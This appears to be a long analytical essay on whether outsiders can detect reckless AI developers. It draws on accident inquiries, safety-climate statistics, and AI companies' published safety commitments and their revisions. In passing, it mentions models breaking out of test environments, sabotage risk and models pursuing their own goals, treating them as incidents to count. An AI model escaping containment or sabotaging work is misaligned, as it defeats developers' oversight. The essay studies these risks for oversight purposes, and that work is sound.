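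The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An outsider could have recognized much earlier that this was implausible for a new and complicated rocket. The managers' estimate would have been good evidence of danger, though it suggests overconfidence more than recklessness.

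NASA redesigned the joint and reorganized its safety offices. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, to which Vaughan gave evidence, found the same pattern. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on many flights without disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. They kept flying after a large piece struck a booster in October 2002. During Columbia's last mission, engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the damaged wing.

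In this case, outsiders had a public warning. In April 2002, ten months before the accident, Richard Blomberg, who had just chaired NASA's independent safety advisory panel, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the shuttle's safety. He was concerned about the long-term effect of tight budgets and postponed improvements. His warning was a reason to examine the whole program more closely, but he did not predict that foam would break a wing, so no one could have used it to identify which flight to stop.

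### A survey before the accident and an inquiry after it

In all these cases, investigators reconstructed the culture after the event. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares such a reconstruction with a measurement taken beforehand, which is rarely possible. In 2003, researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. In November 2004, the platform had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of gas from a well. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Helicopters evacuated most of the staff, while about 35 people stayed and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until they regained control.

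Antonsen compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. The staff had described safety on the platform favorably, but the investigators reported that people had departed from procedures and assessed risks badly, and that managers had not been involved enough. The survey would have reassured anyone who used it to judge Snorre Alpha in 2003, a year before the platform came close to a major disaster.

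The survey had asked people to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, and a more detailed questionnaire might have done better. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) tested that possibility on a Dutch military helicopter squadron in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*. For each of 28 topics, squadron members chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace. The descriptions ranged from a very poor safety culture to an excellent one, and their order was scrambled so that the best answer was not obvious. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

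The researchers then matched the accident investigators' findings to the same descriptions. On the balance between safety and the mission, 52% of respondents had chosen the most advanced description for one item, but the investigators' findings matched lower levels. The findings were also worse than the survey answers on openness and on learning from earlier accidents, though in both sources employees felt able to make safety decisions. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that if the assessment predicted anything, it predicted the opposite of what it found.

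Neither study supports so strong a conclusion. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered, and one collision with a light post is little evidence about the squadron as a whole. Survey respondents also describe ordinary working days, while investigators look for faults on a day that went wrong, so an investigation will nearly always make an organization look worse than a survey does. To show that high scores predict accidents, researchers would need scores from platforms and squadrons that had no accident. The two studies do support the more modest conclusion that a good score is weak reassurance.

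Snorre Alpha also makes it harder to treat rule-breaking as a warning sign. Wackers and Coeckelbergh report that the people who stayed on the platform brought the well under control by violating several safety regulations, including by restoring the main power. NASA lost a shuttle even though the people involved followed the rules. In both cases it mattered whether people understood the danger they faced, and a count of violations does not measure that.

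### What inquiries cannot show

All these inquiries select on the outcome, which was Perrow's objection to accident investigations in general. Suppose there are 200 companies in a dangerous industry and 10 of them have a fatal accident. Inquiries find that 9 of the 10 had fired an internal critic. That sounds damning, but its value depends on the other 190 companies, which nobody has investigated:

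- If 95 of them had also fired a critic, the sign is only 1.8 times as common among companies that had accidents, and about 9% of the companies that show it had one.
- If only 19 of them had, the sign is 9 times as common, and about 32% of the companies that show it had an accident.

The ten inquiry reports would be identical in both situations. The missing count would be hard to make for submersibles even now. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists a handful of other incidents, including two with deaths, and warns that the list may be incomplete because operators do not always report accidents. It also calls Titan an outlier because it found no other deep-diving passenger craft with carbon fiber in its hull. Comparing OceanGate with ordinary operators would therefore mix the effects of its culture with those of its unusual hull material.

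Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger. Investigators know which warning came true, so they can pick it out from the others that managers rejected. They may also describe the outcome as more certain than it was. The Coast Guard writes that the threat of an implosion had grown to "almost a certainty". The Canadian board's laboratory tested offcuts from the hull, and its results were less clear. The cylinder should have survived if all of it had been as strong as the strongest sample, but could have used up more than 82% of its working life before the final dive if it had been as weak as the weakest. The board thinks that other defects and damage probably contributed. If the hull had lasted another season, OceanGate's conduct would have been just as careless, but no inquiry would have documented it.

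Warning signs can be accurate for a long time before anything happens. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and the Columbia board believed that the flaws in NASA's culture had persisted or returned in those years. An observer who predicted a disaster on each of those flights would have been wrong every time, although the program was dangerous.

Inquiries can still show whether a sign tends to be present before an accident, and so whether its absence should reassure anyone. Even a few cases help answer this. For example, nobody resigned in public protest over the O-rings, NASA mostly followed its own procedures, and its leaders sounded confident. The table shows what people could have seen before each accident. "Insiders" means that the sign existed but outsiders had little chance of noticing it.

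| Sign | Challenger | Columbia | 737 MAX | OceanGate | Snorre Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Insiders | Partly public | Insiders | Insiders and industry experts | Survey looked good |
| Security practices | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Governance structure | Insiders | Partly public | Partly public, but common to safe airplanes | Looked good; powerless board | Weak management, found afterward |
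| Leadership statements | Overconfident | Reassuring | Reassuring | Public boast about breaking rules | None reported |
| Safety-staff departures | None reported | None reported | Not a prominent sign | Several, mostly known to insiders | None reported |
| Disregard of own rules or promises | Little; formal waivers | Foam loss accepted despite design rules | Insiders | Insiders | Found afterward |
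| Time from warning to accident | Six months from Boisjoly's memo | Ten months from testimony to Congress | Four months from Pierson's warning | Over five years from Lochridge's report | No warning from the survey |

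## What statistical studies of other industries found

Statistical studies include organizations that had no accident, which accident inquiries leave out, so they can show how much more common a warning sign is in organizations with bad safety records than in others. Most of this research concerns safety climate, the usual measure of safety culture, which is what staff say in surveys about the priority given to safety. Workplaces with a worse climate tend to have more injuries, but the relationship is too weak to identify a dangerous organization by its climate alone.

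### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers usually express this link as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, a climate score would not help predict the number of injuries, and at −1, injuries would fall in exact proportion as the score rose. A meta-analysis pools correlations from many studies and usually adjusts them away from 0, because unreliable questionnaires make a real link look weaker than it is.

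*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled two kinds of comparison. In 27 samples with 27,639 people, researchers compared each worker's view of the safety climate with that worker's own accidents and injuries, and the corrected correlation was only −0.14. In 13 samples with 421 groups, they compared each group's average view with the group's record, and the correlation was −0.39. Averaging reduces the effect of personal quirks, and a group has enough injuries to count, whereas most individuals have none in a given year. The group figure is more relevant for judging an AI developer, although it comes from far less data.

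Disgruntled workers might both criticize their employer and report more injuries, which would create a correlation even if climate had nothing to do with safety. Christian and colleagues therefore separated the studies that used medical or regulatory records from those that used workers' own accounts. For groups, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.42 with official records and −0.21 with workers' accounts. Only two samples used workers' accounts, so the difference may not be real, but the link clearly doesn't depend on disgruntled workers reporting both climate and injuries.

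Official records can miss many injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a government audit suggesting that American workers don't report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline. If careless workplaces hide more of their injuries than careful ones, the link between carelessness and injuries is stronger than the records show.

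### Whether climate or injuries come first

Most of these studies surveyed workers once and counted injuries that had already happened. This limits their use for identifying warning signs, because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may think worse of their employer's safety. Beus and colleagues analyzed the two directions separately. Safety climate had a corrected correlation of −0.24 with later injuries (11 samples, 448 groups), and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later safety climate (10 samples, 251 groups).

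Poor safety climate predicts later injuries, and injuries also worsen later safety climate. The second effect looks slightly stronger, but the difference is too small to rely on with so few samples, and a 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke that mixed individuals and groups found the first effect stronger. A poor survey result after a publicized accident partly reflects the accident itself, so it should not count as a second, independent warning sign.

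The correlation of −0.24 is also only an average. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation ranges from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so climate strongly predicts injuries in some workplaces but not at all in others. It also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, presumably because managers, equipment and the climate itself had time to change. AI developers change faster than most factories, so a climate survey of one probably goes out of date sooner.

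Workers' views of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, the most dependable result for any part of the surveys. Groups that rated their safety procedures more highly had slightly more injuries afterward. With only 96 groups, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support treating well-regarded procedures as evidence of safety.

Many surveys also ask how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues object that this measures the work more than the employer, since drilling for oil offshore is risky under any management. A survey of AI researchers could have the same problem. If staff at one company say they are more frightened of what they are building, it may be because their system is more capable, which would be evidence of danger but not necessarily of recklessness.

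Newer work has not overturned these results. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) still relied on the meta-analyses of about a decade earlier for the claim that climate predicts safety. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American fire departments in two waves. In the first, which covered 275 departments, each extra point for management commitment on a 100-point scale was associated with 2% lower odds that a firefighter had been injured in the past year. But the departments had volunteered, and because the injuries came before the survey, the result doesn't help settle whether the commitment or the lower injury rate came first.

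### American nuclear plants

Of the industries studied, nuclear power is the closest match to advanced AI, because a failure at a nuclear plant could harm many people who do not work there. In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). The survey covered 97% of operating sites, so it almost completely avoids selecting sites by their safety outcomes. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received 2,876 usable responses.

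They then compared each site's average score on 60 questions with eleven measures of its performance, in the same year and the next. The measures came from the regulator and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The table shows seven. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
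|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Power lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across eleven measures and two years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The significant correlations ranged from about −0.26 to −0.45, similar to those found in ordinary workplaces. Safety culture modestly predicted how well a plant would run the following year, and on some measures it correlated more strongly with the next year's results than with the current year's.

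Morrow and colleagues caution that a single survey cannot show that culture caused the results. Some of the measures depend on inspectors' opinions, and an inspector who already distrusts a site may find more wrong with it. Emergency shutdowns and lost power are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. No American reactor melted down in either year, so the study links culture to minor trouble at nuclear plants but does not show whether culture predicts disasters.

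Plant staff gave their highest ratings, an average of 6.5 out of 7, to statements about their own responsibility for safety, but these ratings predicted little. Almost everyone claims to be responsible, so the claim doesn't help distinguish good plants from bad ones. Answers about whether people at the site promptly noticed and reported problems were among the best predictors. An AI researcher's description of how colleagues treat bad news is therefore probably more informative than that researcher's claim to take safety seriously.

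### What a correlation is worth as evidence

A correlation can be converted into a likelihood ratio, which is easier to use. Suppose that climate scores and safety records both follow a bell curve, and divide organizations at the middle of each. If r is the size of the correlation, ignoring the minus sign, then the share of organizations with a worse-than-average climate that also have a worse-than-average record is

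1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.24, this gives 0.5 + 0.077, or about 58%. Among organizations with a better climate, 42% have a worse-than-average record. Because both divisions are at the middle, the percentages also work in the other direction: 58% of organizations with a worse record have a worse climate, compared with 42% of those with a better record. The likelihood ratio is 58/42, or about 1.4.

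| Evidence | Size of correlation | Worse record, if climate is worse | Worse record, if climate is better | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, Christian and colleagues | 0.14 | 54% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Later injuries in groups, Beus and colleagues | 0.24 | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Next year's emergency shutdowns, Morrow and colleagues | 0.27 | 59% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Injuries in groups, either direction, Christian and colleagues | 0.39 | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
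| Next year's chemical impurities, Morrow and colleagues | 0.45 | 65% | 35% | 1.8 |

A Korean survey gives a rough check on these figures without assuming a bell curve. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) covers 5,512 workers, of whom 77 had been injured in the past year. Its raw numbers imply that about half of the injured workers described an unfavorable climate, compared with about a third of the others, which is again a ratio of about 1.4. The paper also reports that an unfavorable climate multiplied the odds of injury by 2.2, after adjusting for differences such as working hours, but a ratio of odds is not directly comparable with the 1.4.

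If a ratio of 1.4 also applied to recklessness, an observer who thought 20% of developers were reckless would put the chance at 26% for a developer with a poor climate. Reaching 90% would take a combined ratio of 36, or about eleven independent signs of this strength. There are only six signs, and they are far from independent.

An extremely poor climate score is stronger evidence of poor safety than one slightly below average. With the same correlation of 0.24, about 19% of the organizations in the worst tenth for climate are also in the worst tenth for safety, compared with 9% of the rest, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 2. Exceptional alarm among a developer's staff is therefore more informative than small differences between companies. Even so, about four in five organizations in the worst tenth for climate would not be in the worst tenth for safety.

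### When more reports are a good sign

Some apparent warning signs can be good signs. In Amy Edmondson's hospital study, the more open units reported more errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she had expected the opposite, and concluded that the rate of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences.

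Eight units are too few to show how common this is, but the differences in management were large. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the strictest units who said that a mistake had left her feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson stressed that the contrast was between small groups within the same hospital. An AI company might also have one team that reports every problem and another that hides them, so a single verdict on the company's culture would not describe both teams accurately.

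A much larger study found a similar pattern in business. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzed more than a million complaints that employees of American companies had made through their employers' own hotlines. Compared with similar firms, companies with one standard deviation more complaints had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in settlements over the next three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a typical company and one that receives more complaints than five sixths of the others.

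Companies with more hotline complaints face fewer lawsuits, probably because employees use a hotline when they expect someone to act on it, and managers can then fix a problem before it reaches a court. But companies that encourage complaints may also be better run in other ways, so the hotline itself may explain little of the difference, which is also small. A high number of complaints doesn't prove that a company is careful, but treating it as proof of recklessness would be a worse mistake.

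Complaints to outsiders seem to mean something different from problems raised internally. In the nuclear study, sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the regulator in the same year (correlation −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures. An observer should therefore separate problems that staff raise internally from those they take outside, as researchers do when they publicly resign from AI developers. Outsiders mostly see the second kind, and a company with few public complaints may have either an excellent internal channel or staff who are afraid to complain.

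The presence of a safety organization can be misleading in the same way. Min and colleagues found that workers whose employers had a union or a safety organization described a better climate but also reported more injuries. Dangerous industries may be more likely to set up these bodies, or workers who have them may find it easier to report an injury. A simple comparison of injury rates would make safety organizations look harmful, when they may only be a response to existing hazards.

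### What outsiders can read from public traces

Outsiders can rarely survey a company's staff, but they can read what employees post publicly. In *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang studied reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. They built a measure of risk from language that was more common in reviews of companies with records of misconduct. The measure helped identify companies with violations even after Campbell and Shang accounted for size, financial performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. It was also associated with later whistleblower complaints.

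Campbell and Shang's finding is encouraging because it means ordinary employees know things about misconduct that journalists and investors do not. But they learned which words in employee reviews were associated with violations by studying a large number of companies and violations. There are only about a dozen leading AI developers and no agreed list of reckless ones, so nobody could build a similar measure for AI alone, and one built on other industries might mostly detect unpaid overtime or pollution. A violation also enters the records only if a regulator finds it. Once a company knows outsiders are reading its reviews, it can ask satisfied employees to write more of them.

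Tom Reader, Alex Gillespie and colleagues (2020) examined a wider range of such evidence in *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations*. An unobtrusive indicator is evidence that people produce for some other purpose, such as a customer complaint, an annual report or a record of an executive's remarks to investors. Researchers can collect this evidence without the organization's permission, including from the years before a failure. Because it doesn't come from a safety questionnaire, it is also less likely to give false reassurance, as staff's answers at Snorre Alpha did a year before its blowout.

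Such traces are less useful for proving what an organization's culture is. An executive may mention safety more often because the company cares about it, or because the company has just had an accident. Researchers need to check an indicator against independent evidence before they trust it, and it is sensible to check whether traces with different authors agree. Customers, former employees and regulators who all describe a company as ignoring warnings are less likely to share a bias than a hundred reviewers on one website.

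### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

All of these studies rely on events that happen often enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose each of 63 nuclear sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Researchers would wait about 16 years on average to see one, and about 800 years to see fifty. With a dozen AI developers at the same yearly risk, they would wait about 83 years on average to see one. Researchers therefore have to study smaller, more frequent events, and can learn about catastrophes this way only if both have the same causes.

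Some kinds of neglect cause both minor and serious injuries. A factory that neglects its machine guards will have many cut fingers and, eventually, a lost arm. Beus and colleagues expected safety climate to predict minor injuries better than serious ones, because minor ones are more common and often come first. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.26 when researchers included minor injuries and −0.08 when they counted only the more serious ones. However, only two samples, with 50 groups in total, counted only the more serious injuries, so the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

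In hazardous industries, minor injuries can be a poor guide to disasters, because a plant can prevent slips on the stairs while neglecting its reactor. Of the eleven measures at the nuclear sites, only worker accidents and forced power losses had no significant link to the overall culture score or any of its parts in 2010, and only worker accidents had no significant link to the overall score in 2011. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control.

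Unplanned shutdowns at a nuclear plant are a better proxy for serious accidents, because they involve the same equipment and decisions. For an AI developer, an event such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a safeguard failing in use would be a closer equivalent than a service outage or an embarrassing chatbot answer. Counts of these events would still need careful interpretation, because a developer that looks harder for escapes will find more of them. Researchers also don't know how well such events predict a catastrophe, because no AI developer has yet caused one that they could compare with its earlier record.

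## Published commitments compared with conduct

AI developers have made public promises about safety for several years, and outsiders can compare some of those promises with what the companies later did. The comparison is useful only if it separates four things that people call a broken promise.

### Breach, silent change, open revision and escape clause

A developer breaches a commitment when it acts against a promise that is still in force. Management may have decided that keeping the promise was too burdensome, or the company may have lost track of it. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own safety framework. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses, so a company that discloses small breaches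 can look worse than one that hides large ones.

In a silent change, the developer rewrites or deletes a promise without telling anyone. This is usually the most suspicious of the four because it avoids the questions an announcement would raise, though it may also be an oversight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's April 2025 revision of its framework had narrowed a promise to test specially trained versions of its models. OpenAI's list of changes left this out, so readers could find it only by comparing the two texts.

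In an openly explained revision, the developer announces what it is dropping and why. Outsiders can then judge the reasons, and the company's reputation usually suffers somewhat. But openness doesn't prove that the reasons are good, and a revision deserves more suspicion if it comes just as the promise was about to become burdensome.

An escape clause is part of the original promise and states when the promise stops applying, so a developer that uses the clause honestly has kept its word. The clause mostly shows how little the promise was worth to begin with, so an observer should discount the promise when the company publishes it rather than when the company invokes the clause.

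None of the four is recklessness in itself. A late report may endanger nobody, and a company that promises little can keep every promise while knowingly running a serious risk.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights.

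These scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company earned a point only if the researchers found company documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. They deliberately ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. Suppose one company takes 27 of the 30 actions the indicators describe and documents 12, while another takes 18 and documents them all. The first scores 40% and the second 60%, although the first has done more of what it promised. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the company wrote the evidence itself.

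A company can also score low because the commitments suited it badly. Some signatories do not develop large models and had few weights to protect, and Apple signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, received the six highest scores. The companies building the most powerful systems looked the most trustworthy on this measure, so it is of little use for identifying the most dangerous projects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to publish the evidence.

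### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI earned its top score for a period in which, by most accounts, it failed to keep a more specific promise. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to spend four years looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction, and it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. The pledge looked credible because researchers would be using chips that could otherwise have trained or run products.

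In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

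A breach is still hard to prove, because the pledge had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years or very little at first and most of it at the end. The pledge was also for 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units then, the pledge came to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 400 units a year by the fourth year, 5 would be about 1%. OpenAI had also promised the computing for work on the problem, not only for the team, so it could count related work elsewhere in the company.

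When American senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise made in July 2023, but it was easier to keep because "safety efforts" could include filters that stop a chatbot from producing offensive text, which do nothing to control a superhuman system. Neither version came with figures that outsiders could check.

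OpenAI most likely broke its commitment and then changed it without saying so, although the case for a breach rests largely on anonymous sources and the four-year period does not end until July 2027. The apparent breach is still more serious evidence of recklessness than a missed reporting deadline, because OpenAI had publicly described the risk, named a step that would reduce it, and then apparently withheld most of what it had promised.

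### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better-documented case because the company keeps the old versions online. The original version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

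Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if its own AI would help in the defense. It would do this in consultation with governments and make its case in public as far as possible. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

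Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that this second version of the policy broadened the exception in the first. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

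The table lists the main changes. Most come from the changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still the current edition in early December.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Wider exception; full tests at least every six months instead of three |
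| March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the next danger level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Exempts sophisticated insiders from the main security standard |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the company's outside trustees request external review of risk reports |
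| May 2026 | 3.3 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Guarantees the full risk reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all cleared staff |

The presentation and timing of revisions are more informative than their number, because some revisions strengthened oversight. Anthropic openly recorded the promise it dropped in March 2025 in its changelog, but in the summary on its website it called the update minor and mentioned only the replacement commitment. This falls somewhere between an open revision and a silent change. The exemption for insiders took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the relevant security standard. The company said that so few employees were capable of stealing a model that the exemption barely affected the risk. That may be correct, but a company trying to avoid missing its own standard would have made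 the same change at the same time.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of an openly explained revision. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy adds the argument that if one company paused alone, careless rivals might simply take the lead.

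Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months and one large randomized trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this situation would seem to be raising a false alarm.

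Karnofsky also believed that the old policy would soon have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by governments. He saw no way to do that in time except by stopping development, "potentially for years". He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had crossed the line. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he led the policy, so he is not a neutral judge.

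In those weeks Anthropic raised a safety threshold as its models were approaching it, which shows why outsiders worry. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. If the model could, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling this ability out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 raised the threshold to a model that could double the speed of AI progress. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic did not come up with it for this model's sake, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

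The old promise had some effect on conduct, even though Anthropic announced no pause while it was in force. Karnofsky credits it with getting many busy departments to cooperate on filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. He doubts the company would have made the filters as strong without it. If he is right, a promise can make a developer more careful even if the developer would not keep it in all circumstances.

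### The case against the revision

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and should lose trust as a result, even if the new policy is better. Mowshowitz also thanks the company for its honesty. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had scolded one skeptic for failing to see how clear the conditions for a pause were. Hubinger later replied that he had only said what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

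In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but he accepted that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The most damaging part of the critics' case is that, for more than two years, the company benefited from a stronger promise than its leaders now say they meant to make.

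Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, have mixed views of the revision. They never expected Anthropic to pause, so they consider the loss of its pledge smaller than many critics do. They value the new risk reports, which explain the company's decisions to go ahead and cover some models that only its staff can use. But they believe that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also note that Anthropic largely grades its own work, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

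### What Anthropic did afterward

Anthropic's record under the new policy is short but fairly good. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, in line with its schedule. It also promised to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. But the company chose a goal it expected to be able to meet, and it judged the result itself.

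The policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with an extremely capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a developer has the strongest incentive to cut corners. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

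*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it was delaying training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to make the weights harder to steal and the model better behaved. It also reports that the company began moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the delay somewhat differently, as a later public release and limits on employees' use of the model. He also quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the release of new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

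Anthropic announced a pause nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, having announced none while the pledge was in force. Someone who had read only the policy would have expected the opposite. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week pause is probably too short to meet that test, and it is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much harm, though other news also affects share prices.

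The delay also came with a request for the regulation that Williams and Freund had said Anthropic should seek more actively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws that would require outside testing and limit how quickly AI can improve itself, though he still calls a full halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

Other large developers had made their promises conditional before Anthropic rewrote its own. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Google DeepMind had written in February that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend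 on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Meta published a less obvious condition the same month. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. But if a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's would not uniquely enable it, and the promise would lapse without an announcement. Anthropic had ruled out this kind of reasoning in its 2023 footnote.

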